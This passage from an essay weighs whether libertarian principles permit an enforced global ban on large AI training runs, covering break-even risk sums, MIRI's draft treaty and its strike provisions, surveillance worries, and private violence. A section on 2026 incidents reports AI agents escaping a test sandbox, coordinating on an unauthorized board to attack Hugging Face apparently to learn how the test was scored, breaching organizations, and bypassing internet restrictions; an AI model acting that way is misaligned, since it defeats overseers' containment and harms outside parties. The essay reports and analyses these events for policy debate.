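Suppose, for illustration, that the ban would halve the risk of extinction (*r* = 0.5) but add a 20 percent chance of a war that kills half of humanity (*q* = 0.2, *d* = 0.5). The expected death toll from the war is then 0.1 of humanity, or 800 million of the 8 billion people alive.

| Chance of extinction without a ban | Expected deaths the ban averts | Expected deaths from added war risk | Result |
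|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.96 billion | 0.8 billion | The ban passes |
| 20% | 0.8 billion | 0.8 billion | It breaks even |
| 2% | 0.08 billion | 0.8 billion | It fails |

Even odds would pass comfortably, as Aaronson's commenter thought, because the ban would avert 2 billion expected deaths. (The sum counts some people twice, since nobody can die in both the war and the extinction. Correcting for this lowers the break-even point from 20 percent to about 18.)

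A commenter in an online discussion of the op-ed reached nearly the same limits without the arithmetic. He thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the risk above 99 percent, and that a much greater risk of nuclear war would be worth accepting in that case. He called the plan "absolutely insane" for someone who puts the risk below 20 percent, as he said he and most AI experts do. He was frightened of AI and supported efforts to reach an international treaty, but he thought bombing Chinese data centers would be suicidal.

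The transhumanist philosopher Max More took a similar view of the force involved. In a passage quoted in *AI Apocalypse* (2023), he called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and tougher measures, especially bombing data centers, "even worse." That ranking makes sense if extinction is unlikely, because the milder measure then does less damage. If extinction is 99 percent likely, the ranking reverses, because a six-month pause would barely reduce the danger and only an enforced ban would be worth the damage it does.

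The other figures matter as much as *p*. If smugglers and secret laboratories meant the ban removed only a tenth of the risk, it would break even only if extinction were otherwise certain. If the ban instead added only a 2 percent chance of war, it would break even at a 2 percent chance of extinction. So two people who agree about AI can still disagree about the ban because one of them is more afraid of how a nuclear power would respond.

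The calculation should also include Thierer's objection about lost technology. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented a fifth of those deaths over the thirty years of a ban, the ban leads to another 360 million deaths, or 4.5 percent of humanity, and the break-even point rises from 20 percent to 29. Counting future generations lowers the break-even point, because the survivors of a war that kills half of humanity can still have children, while extinction leaves no survivors. Someone who thinks this makes extinction ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive would accept the ban at 2 percent. A consequentialist libertarian therefore has to say how much future generations matter before he can say how much risk is enough.

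### What a threshold would have to contain

A rights-based libertarian can't settle the matter with this sum, whatever numbers he uses, because it adds up the deaths of different people and subtracts one total from another. Nozick thought nobody may do that with people's rights. At 99 percent, the ban saves on average about 3.2 billion more lives than it takes, but the cleaner killed in the bombed data center does not benefit from that.

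A catastrophe exception needs a threshold, a point below which the right holds even when violating it would do more good than harm. Philosophers call this kind of view threshold deontology. Nozick did not specify the threshold, and the word "catastrophe" is too vague to set one.

A libertarian who accepts a catastrophe exception has to choose how much harm is enough to trigger it. The death of everyone surely is, but if a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity were also enough, a severe pandemic could justify the same powers. He also has to choose how probable the harm must be. Almost any new technology has some conceivable chance of ending the world, so an exception that applied at one in a billion could justify overriding rights to stop almost any of them.

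He also needs a standard of proof, a rule for how good the evidence behind the probability must be. Suppose a hundred people watch a show and only ten bought tickets. There is a 90 percent chance that a person picked at random sneaked in, but few people would want a court to punish that person on that figure alone. Courts want evidence about the particular person. Bailey, Chilson and Cowen mostly object to the quality of Yudkowsky's evidence, and none of them gives his own estimate of the chance of extinction in these articles.

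Requiring evidence about the particular person creates another problem for the airstrike. Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that the whole world keeps building larger systems. If it took fifty more training runs to reach a superintelligence, and each contributed equally to a 99 percent chance of extinction, each would contribute about 2 percentage points. The case against any single run could then be weak even if the case against all fifty was overwhelming. To support the airstrike, a libertarian who thinks that people answer only for their own acts would have to accept force against runs that were probably harmless. He might accept a lower standard of proof for closing a laboratory than for killing the people in it.

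A standard of proof can also be too strict for anyone to meet. Rothbard wanted proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but for extinction that proof might come too late to use. Someone who insists on it isn't waiting for more evidence, and should admit that he would let the right stand even if everyone died. A usable exception has to rest on indirect evidence, such as experiments, near misses and smaller failures.

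### Being the outlier

Another commenter in the discussion of the op-ed thought Yudkowsky should be slow to take extreme actions because he knows that his estimate of the risk is far above those of most experts. The commenter thought this applied even if Yudkowsky had already lowered his estimate to allow for their disagreement and was still near 99 percent. If each person acts on his own estimate, the most frightened person decides for everyone, even when most of the others think the action will do harm.

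If nine of ten experts put the risk at 5 percent and the tenth puts it at 99, the average is 14.4 percent, which is below the break-even point in the example, and the median is 5 percent. A government that relied only on the tenth expert would start planning airstrikes to enforce the ban, but one that gave all ten equal weight would refuse it.

The tenth expert might still be right, and the number of experts who disagree with him doesn't show whether he is. The commenter also acknowledged that Yudkowsky was recommending an action to governments rather than taking it himself, which is much less troubling because governments will also hear from experts with views closer to the middle. So the objection limits what the other nine should let him do, but he can still try to persuade them. An alliance that adopted his estimate without persuading them, however, would be doing what the commenter feared,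 with far more powerful weapons than any individual has.

### The evidence by late 2026

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question, now three years old, is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024). It covered 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The superforecasters' estimate that a reader used to price Soares's insurance was far lower, at 0.38 percent before 2100.

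All of these medians fall below the 20 percent at which the ban broke even, but they are far above the risk people accept from airplanes or power plants. A libertarian who calls the danger "science fiction" has to explain why so many people who build these systems disagree. Still, without a record of past cases, a survey can show what informed people believe but not whether that belief meets a standard of proof.

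The evidence about what AI can do has changed much more. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can finish half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, over 270 times as long and about as far as METR's tests can reliably measure. Bailey was right in 2023 that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, and Hanson could reasonably say then that AI systems were too weak to do much harm, but neither remark can safely be applied to the systems of 2026.

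Bailey's point about bad foresight also applies to people who expected slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and superforecasters, reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating how fast AI is improving. Faster progress leaves less time for learning by trial and error, though it doesn't show that more capable systems will try to hurt anyone.

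That method had a serious test in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

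These incidents support one of Yudkowsky's premises, that developers can't reliably tell what their systems will try to do. They also count against Chilson's claim that programmers write the goals and plans. Hanson thought a revolt would be hard to organize, but hundreds of agents organized an attack without anyone asking them to. However, those agents all belonged to one company and were in a single test, while Hanson was writing about competing systems from many companies.

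But breaking into a software company is very far from killing everyone. METR found no plan to harm people, and the agents did not permanently escape human control. An attack meant to reveal how a test is scored could be an early sign of systems that will do anything to reach a goal, or a fault that better isolation would fix. Aaronson said in 2023 that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might be enough for him to support a pause, and these break-ins did not cause one.

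Bailey could say that people noticed the failure, contained it and learned from it. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Yet on 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped that run too. The company is learning from its errors, but it is still making them as its systems become more capable.

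Such incidents should change someone's mind only to the extent that they would be more likely if Yudkowsky were right. Hanson also expected AI systems to misbehave sometimes, so they can't be enormously more likely on Yudkowsky's view. If they were twice as likely in a world headed for extinction, someone who began with a 5 percent estimate of extinction should move to a little under 10 percent and would still refuse the ban in the example. Someone who began at 15 percent should move to about 26 percent and would now accept the ban, if he was willing to decide by the calculation at all.

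## Whether enforcement could work and stay limited

Even if someone's estimate of the danger passes the break-even test, a catastrophe exception justifies an enforced shutdown only if the force is necessary, would prevent the disaster, and stops when the emergency ends. Similarly, most people would let a hiker caught in a blizzard break into a locked cabin, but they would object if his own tent could keep him warm or if the cabin had lost its roof, and they would expect him to leave when the storm ended. Critics of the op-ed doubt that the shutdown would meet any of the three conditions.

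### Striking a country that never signed

One of Yudkowsky's defenders said he had merely described how states enforce treaties. A critic replied that armed force backs few treaties. Governments usually comply because the other side would otherwise stop complying or impose sanctions. Another critic knew of no treaty that approved force against a non-signatory that hadn't attacked a member first. Many experts feared that nuclear weapons would spread, yet governments never signed an agreement to bomb the reactors of countries that didn't join.

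Yudkowsky, who had admitted that such a strike would be extraordinary, answered that a ban that needed every country's consent would be impossible, since any country could block it. As a precedent, he cited the 1981 Israeli airstrike that destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

The second critic thought Israel was right to strike Osirak, but pointed out that the strike was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it. Yudkowsky's main defense of the ban is that the force used to enforce it would be lawful. Osirak may support a catastrophe exception, but it can't show that bombing a non-signatory would be lawful.

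Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is also a poor guide to striking a nuclear-armed state. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, so it could do little to retaliate. Israel also had to destroy only one reactor, which Iraq couldn't copy, whereas the owners of a trained AI system can send copies of it to another country. The alliance would therefore have to strike before the training run ended, on whatever evidence it had by then.

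The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organization, has since drafted legal terms for the airstrike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or other actor, inside or outside the agreement, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks to military strikes on chips and buildings. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. A member that strikes must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and may not use the strike to take territory or change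 a government. Abecassis describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition.

The article supplies many of the safeguards that the op-ed left out, but its protections for bystanders are weaker. Members must minimize harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," so the cleaner in the data center has little protection if the mission requires bombing it at night. Members also agree not to treat a measured strike as aggression, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, which it extends to pre-emptive attacks on projects that have not yet hurt anyone. A follower of Rothbard would reject this, as he rejects the ban itself, because nobody has begun an overt attack.

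An Executive Council reviews each strike afterwards. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the council initially consists of the United States and China and acts by unanimous consensus, so it could presumably condemn an American strike only if the United States agreed. *Article XII*, an earlier version on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also required the council to report to a conference of all the members, but the November 2025 draft omits that step.

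The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite suggest that one strike is rarely enough. Ten years after the strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, following the Gulf War, UN inspectors were overseeing the destruction of Iraq's weapons programs, and Iraq was bombed again in 1998 when it failed to comply. Governments tried to stop Iran with sanctions, then reportedly with Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that wrecked many of its centrifuges in 2010, and then with Israeli and American airstrikes in June 2025. These efforts may well have delayed nuclear weapons, but it is hard to describe a power as an emergency measure when governments keep using it for decades.

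### Ultimatums to nuclear powers

In one of the fuller replies to the op-ed, a critic imagined the threat reversed. Xi Jinping decides AI is about to kill everyone and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research before China bombs the data centers of Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the Americans would comply at under 1 percent, because they would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in once would invite more ultimatums, from China and from others. They would more likely speed up their research, neglect safety and hide their data centers. At the deadline, China would have to back down, having made matters worse, or start a war with a nuclear power.

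The critic granted that Yudkowsky's threat would come from many countries acting under a treaty, but expected a nuclear power outside the treaty to respond in much the same way. The critic also thought that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have better choices, such as spending trillions of dollars on alignment research and cutting off a defiant country's trade, internet access and chips.

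A small model helps to separate these two arguments. Suppose a government expects to gain *G* by finishing a superintelligence and to lose *L* if the alliance strikes first, and thinks the chance of a strike is *s*. It will go ahead if

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*

or, rearranged, if *s* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*). A government that values the prize at nine times the loss will stop only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the alliance will strike. If it comes to believe that the machine would kill its own people too, *G* is negative and it will stop without any threat. So the critic is right that shared fear would do most of the work. The threat is for a government that doesn't share the fear, and such a government is also the hardest to deter.

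Yudkowsky wants the alliance to announce well in advance what it would attack. He argued in 2023 that if the allies believed a Russian data center might kill everyone, they would strike it even if they were certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought the worst situation would be for Russia to mistake a sincere threat for a bluff, and that this would be true even if the allies were wrong about AI. This is a good argument for clarity, but it gives Russia no reason to accept that the allies are entitled to strike.

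Yudkowsky's 2026 essay adds two historical examples of misread warnings. On one view, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read the polite wording of British warnings as weakness, and a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein into Kuwait. Yudkowsky then imagines North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips and building an unmonitored data center. He says diplomats should tell North Korea that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless it shuts down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it, but he would still support the strike despite that possibility. He again denies ever proposing the first use of nuclear weapons, and he considers the taboo against it one of the great achievements of the postwar era.

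North Korea is an easier case than Russia because, in the example, it needs stolen chips and both superpowers oppose it. Russia has thousands of warheads and could expect an alliance to hesitate. A critic of the 2026 essay argued that governments tend to make the largest commitments they can, retreat partway and then declare success. If Russia concluded from this record that the allies would follow through only 80 percent of the time, the threat would fail in the example above. The allies would then have to bomb a nuclear power or let the ban collapse. A clear warning would probably lower the risk of an accidental war but also make it harder for the allies to change their minds.

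They might also be wrong about what was in the building. The person who gave the Silicon Valley example worried that a hostile AI could plant false evidence of a data center that did not exist, much as false claims about Iraq's weapons preceded the 2003 war. The draft treaty gives its members some protection against this, because a member must let inspectors in within 24 hours if the Executive Council approves an inspection. A non-signatory has no agreed procedure for proving its innocence, although it could invite inspectors itself.

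### The fear of a police state

Monitoring would begin on the first day, even if the alliance never ordered a strike. Haldar argues in *AI doomers will doom us* that this monitoring would require a global police state. Officials would have to look inside every data center, and manufacturers would have to make chips that report forbidden uses. Because people can also train AI on ordinary processors, officials would end up policing all computation and would have to ban encryption. They would have to watch every chip factory, and then electricity use, to catch anyone training in secret. Haldar expects that an agency with these powers would soon start policing other technologies in the name of saving humanity.

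The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered surveillance on that scale in his work on what he calls the vulnerable world. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls do little harm, but a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. If such an invention let a few people kill hundreds of millions with ordinary materials, Bostrom thinks only constant worldwide surveillance could stop them. In his most detailed illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that records sound and video for software to check. He offers this as one reason in favor of surveillance without concluding that it would be justified overall, a distinction his critics sometimes miss.

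One of these critics argued that such a state would not even make catastrophe less likely. It could prevent dangerous inventions only while it stayed in power, so it would crush dissent and suppress any new technology, even a harmless one, that might create rivals. It would need advanced AI to interpret the recordings and might keep nuclear weapons to put down revolts, so it would itself be building the most dangerous technologies. Nothing would hold its rulers to their original purpose, and no other government would be left to correct them. Historical evidence favors the critic here, because states have often killed their own citizens in enormous numbers.

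The critic would rather people invented faster and in more directions, because some inventions are antidotes to others. In the simplest case, the urn holds one black ball and one white ball that neutralizes it. Drawing both together is safe, but drawing them one at a time carries an even chance of getting the black one first. A reader objected that inventing an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An engineered virus might need only one release, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people. For AI, the antidote would presumably be a friendly superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues think nobody knows how to build. The critic's warning about the surveillance state can therefore be right even if the case for speed is wrong.

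At present, enforcing a ban on large training runs does not require anything like the freedom tag. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC's machines come only from ASML, so inspectors can track chips instead of people. The slide Haldar describes, from data centers to all computation, begins only when dangerous systems no longer need so many of these chips.

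Concentrated power is a separate worry. *Rules before Governance (AI edition)*, which started an online debate in 2023, warned that governments and approved companies would build powerful AI for surveillance while forbidding everyone else to experiment. One participant replied that Yudkowsky's ban covers governments too. Another asked how anyone would discover a secret American project, and the answer was to let Chinese and Russian inspectors into American chip plants and American inspectors into theirs. The draft treaty applies a similar idea to medium-sized training runs, which would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site. This should make it harder for either superpower to cheat the other. But a researcher in Brazil would have to satisfy both, and would have little protection if they agreed to abuse their power.

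Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the monitoring, but think the current course is more dangerous for freedom. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and if the system obeyed its makers, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This reply is hard to reconcile with their own forecast, because a superintelligence can make someone a dictator only if that person can control it. If the chance of controlling it were 10 percent, the chance of such a dictatorship would be at most 10 percent, and in the other cases everyone might be dead. The treaty could produce a dictatorship even if nobody built a superintelligence. How much this risk counts against the treaty depends partly on how bad authoritarian survival is compared with extinction, as in the counterexample from LessWrong.

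### What nuclear nonproliferation shows

Yudkowsky answers the police-state charge with the precedent of nuclear nonproliferation. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought was the only way to keep every country from getting them. The International Atomic Energy Agency has never directed ordinary people's daily lives. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite hating each other, because neither expected to do well out of a nuclear war.

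The critic who doubted that governments follow through also doubted this comparison. North Korea signed the nuclear nonproliferation treaty and still built a bomb. The Soviet Union joined the ban on biological weapons, then ran a secret program called Biopreparat from 1975 until the early 1990s. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence agencies did not detect it for most of that time. The critic concluded that an AI treaty would mostly restrain the countries and companies that were already careful.

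A reader replied that North Korea's first nuclear test came 21 years after it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its government was highly motivated to build a bomb. Whether a similar delay in AI would be enough depends on how people used it. Twenty years might let researchers solve alignment, or at least learn that they couldn't. But if Yudkowsky is right, a single failure of the AI treaty would kill everyone, while the nuclear treaty can fail once or twice and still be worthwhile.

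The incentives differ too, because both superpowers expected to lose a nuclear war, whereas a government may think that whoever builds a superintelligence first will win everything. The critic suspected that this belief is false, but a government that holds it will still act on it. Uranium enrichment is also easier to police than computation, because it needs rare material and large, specialized machinery, and gives off heat, vibration and radiation. A country might hide a training run by spreading it across thousands of ordinary servers. The reader doubted that this would work, because training needs fast connections between chips, and even 1 percent of the world's processors would be easy to notice.

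Another opponent of an AI pause, writing in 2023, thought leaks would make a ban harmful as well as ineffective. The researchers who cared least about safety would move to countries without the ban or rent computers there remotely. The government might also forget to restrict hardware. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, as the writer expected, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. That would make the sudden advance that RobertM's commenter expected at the end of a pause even larger. The writer thought most of the danger from AI comes from such jumps, because they leave researchers little time to correct mistakes.

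The draft treaty would close many loopholes by covering remote work, monitoring chip production and restricting research into better AI chips. Article I of *If Anyone Builds It* would deny countries outside the agreement both powerful AI chips and the means of making them. But the treaty closes each loophole by restricting more people. The nuclear precedent shows that states can control a dangerous material without a world dictatorship, but not that they can also control the many people who might learn to do without that material.

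### How low the limit would go

Yudkowsky's claim that a ban would affect few people assumes that the offense is spending billions of dollars on an illegal data center. The draft sets a much lower limit, requiring owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one in a well-funded university laboratory. Chilson reported that the limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book was eight of the best GPUs.

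The draft also limits training directly. It prohibits any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires permission for any that uses more than 10<sup>22</sup>. If an H100 does about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the higher one. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, starting with GPT-4, so the treaty would stop them from repeating work they had already done, though they could go on using the existing models.

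Like the op-ed's ceiling on computing power, these limits would have to fall as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit on unmonitored chips would fall as follows.

| Years after the ban begins | Limit starting at 16 H100s | Limit starting at 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|
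| 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. The falling limit would reach the more powerful home computers within three or four years. Setting the limit at 16 chips instead of eight would delay this by less than eight months. A single discovery could also make this happen much sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years' progress at once.

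Scher and colleagues acknowledge that home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. They propose to stop the trend by restricting the research that causes it. This protects the owners of home computers, but it does so by enforcing limits on research instead of on their machines. Treaty members would have to prevent prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. To check compliance, inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The draft says penalties may need to be severe, and a footnote suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

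Enforcement would still affect only a small share of the world's population. The draft estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Even the larger figure is fewer than one person in 100,000. This may reassure a consequentialist libertarian. But for a rights-based libertarian, a professor's right to publish an algorithm is just as strong even if few people want to publish one.

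The American precedents are not very reassuring either. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. The United States also classed encryption as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. In both cases officials restricted what private people could do with their own discoveries, and the nuclear secrecy rule remains in force long after the war that gave rise to it.

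An exception should also have conditions for ending it. The draft improves on the op-ed by suggesting some, such as years of success in alignment research and broad agreement that the field's methods work. But it adds that world leaders might also want to solve unemployment, the concentration of power and geopolitical instability before they lift the ban. Governments may never solve any of these, so an emergency power against extinction could become a permanent power over the economy. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but the treaty would continue unless they changed it. A libertarian would want it to lapse unless they renewed it.

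A country that left the treaty would not regain the freedom to build superintelligence. It would have to give twelve months' notice, and during that year the coalition may remove its ability to pursue superintelligence. Article XII would then apply to it as it does to any non-signatory. This is consistent if the danger is real, since leaving a treaty can't give a country the right to endanger everyone. It also means that the coalition's authority doesn't really come from its members' consent.

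### Sabotage between rivals and voluntary restraint

When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the draft treaty in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think force may restrain AI without any treaty. They expect each great power to sabotage any rival that gets close to dominating the world through AI, because such a rival would be a threat whether it kept control of its AI or lost it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the great powers' situation.

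Under this arrangement, states coerce each other. A government might begin by secretly sabotaging a rival's training runs, then escalate to overt cyberattacks or, as a last resort, to bombing data centers. The aim is to stop any one country from gaining a monopoly of power, not to stop AI altogether, so companies could keep developing systems that rival states didn't find threatening. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to track high-end chips to keep them from terrorists and small rogue states, so chip owners would still be monitored.

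A libertarian might prefer this arrangement because it has no worldwide regulator and no general ban on research. But nobody has consented to it, and it has even fewer rules than the treaty. An engineer could lose years of work to foreign sabotage and have no legal recourse. The strategy does add one protection missing from the op-ed by recommending that data centers be built far from cities. This would protect nearby residents if the centers were bombed, but not the people working inside.

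Deterrence may not stay stable, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that each side must be able to see and sabotage what the other is building. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, "a dangerously unstable situation." Missile strikes are also the option that the op-ed's critics feared most.

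The best argument that the treaty is necessary is that if rival governments are going to attack each other's data centers anyway, Article XII might reduce the violence by making them try sanctions and inspections first. MIRI presents the treaty as an alternative to states acting on their own. The argument depends on a forecast of how governments will behave, and someone who expects them to tolerate each other's projects would see the treaty as adding violence.

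The heads of some AI companies have proposed much milder measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). These promises are voluntary, so even Rothbard could have accepted them, but they leave other companies free to carry on. Three days later, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

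## Whether the same reasoning would license private violence

The op-ed and the draft treaty would let only governments use force. Most people would find that natural, because they think a government may do things that a private person may not, such as collecting taxes or running prisons. Many libertarians deny that governments have such special rights. If they accept that states may bomb a data center to prevent extinction, they have to explain why a frightened citizen may not attack one too.

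### One morality for states and citizens

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke, whose theory of rights Nozick took as his starting point, thought that people without a government would each have the right to punish wrongdoers, and that a government may punish them only because its citizens have handed that right over. Nozick agreed, writing that no "new rights and powers arise" when people join the private protection agency that grows into his minimal state.

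The anarchist Michael Huemer makes the point more bluntly in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a village troubled by vandals, where one resident captures a few of them at gunpoint, locks them in his basement, and demands payment from his neighbors, threatening to lock up anyone who refuses. Nearly everyone would call this kidnapping and extortion, yet governments do much the same, and Huemer finds no good reason to judge them by a gentler standard.

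Huemer allows force in an emergency. If a lifeboat is sinking and the other passengers won't bail, he argues, one passenger may threaten them to make them do it. This resembles a catastrophe exception, and it applies to private individuals as well as governments. Neither may go further than the emergency requires.

Applied to AI, this view seems to lead somewhere alarming:

1. A state may use force only where a private person in the same position could use it.
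2. Large AI training runs threaten to kill everyone.
3. That threat permits states to stop the runs by force, including an airstrike if nothing milder works.
4. Therefore a private person may also use force to stop them.

Someone who thinks governments have special authority can reject the first premise. Bailey and Chilson would reject the second, and Rothbard the third. Yudkowsky accepts the second and third, so he has to either claim that governments have special authority or show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

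### The quarrel over a "call for violence"

Critics put a version of this argument to Yudkowsky soon after the op-ed. In *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, an article for his newsletter Pirate Wires, Solana compared people who fear AI to opponents of abortion, and said the only opponents of abortion he had ever believed were those who bombed clinics. He asked why the others weren't doing the same if they really thought babies were being killed in a building down the street. He concluded that most AI pessimists don't believe what they say either, and that Yudkowsky, who mostly went on podcasts, had no plans to arm himself. But he warned that unstable people might take the predictions seriously, and told Yudkowsky to stop before he got someone killed.

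Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Solana blames believers whatever they do, calling them insincere if they stay peaceful and holding them responsible if a stranger turns violent. Solana could be right on both counts, since most believers might be insincere while a few dangerous people are sincere. Solana's test of sincerity is weaker, because a person can think that abortion is murder and also think that a bomb would kill more people without ending abortion.

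Solana doesn't object to every exception, either. He wrote that if someone showed him real evidence of an impending apocalypse, he might say "okay, maybe bomb the nerds." He would presumably want the air force to do the bombing, but his own test would require him to do it himself.

A milder form of the charge came up in an online discussion, where one participant said he wasn't defending violence but found it inconsistent for people who expect extinction never to discuss it. Someone replied that an extreme act might be justified if a person knew for certain it was the only way to save humanity, but that nobody knows this. The first participant answered that people never act on perfect knowledge, and that a very high probability of doom should be enough. But a person can be nearly certain of the danger and still have no reason to think a particular attack would reduce it.

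Yudkowsky began answering such charges before the op-ed. In February 2023 he accused opponents of inventing a story that alignment researchers advocate violence. When they pointed out that he favored an enforced treaty, he said that by violence he meant "individuals initiating force," and that he still wanted police officers to exist. The phrase echoes the libertarian rule against initiating force, but that rule also covers governments. By limiting it to individuals, Yudkowsky assumed a difference between states and citizens that contradicts the first premise.

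Mowshowitz defended Yudkowsky, as Yudkowsky had defended himself, by arguing that people ordinarily take a "call for violence" to mean a call for a crime, the launching of a war, or some other specific and imminent attack. Police may shoot a bank robber, but nobody accuses supporters of laws against bank robbery of calling for violence, and the willingness to shoot is meant to deter robberies. Mowshowitz also urged his readers not to commit any violence over AI.

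But his own definition includes launching a war, and an airstrike on a country that never signed the treaty might start one. In a discussion of the TIME essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that supporting a treaty "with teeth" doesn't mean accepting every other idea that sounds equally extreme. Another replied that the phrase obscures the fact that the proposal involves war. Liron Shapira, who also wants a strictly enforced treaty, later argued that force as a last resort is standard for any governance proposal. His argument holds for tax laws and speed limits, but it applies less clearly to an airstrike on a non-signatory.

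One LessWrong commenter, a German who had also spent time in Iran and South Africa, couldn't understand why people use different words for a killing when the killer has a government's permission, since the victim dies either way. The commenter's examples included the American police who shot Breonna Taylor in her home and the police who cleared protesters from the German village of Lützerath so that a company could mine the coal beneath it. Another reader replied that people do recognize state violence as violence, and that the essay under discussion had explicitly said so.

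The commenter wouldn't bomb a data center even if the government approved, and therefore wouldn't ask the government to do it. This reasoning applies the first premise in the opposite direction. If states and citizens have the same permissions, a person who is sure that citizens may not bomb data centers can conclude that states may not either. The commenter still respected Yudkowsky for being frank, and thought anyone who wants the treaty to work has to support violent enforcement if diplomacy fails.

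### Why an attack would accomplish nothing

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in an essay in April 2026, three days after the attack on Sam Altman's house. Much of the essay explains why force is easier to live with when people can predict and avoid it, but his answer to the argument about private violence is that such violence could not prevent extinction.

He argues that everyone in the industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided that the work was too dangerous and tried to close the laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would go to other companies. Any secret one researcher holds, others will eventually find. Companies want more AI chips than Nvidia can make, so if one company disappeared, the others would buy its share. If one of twenty equal-sized companies closed and the other nineteen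 bought its chips, the world would do as much training as before.

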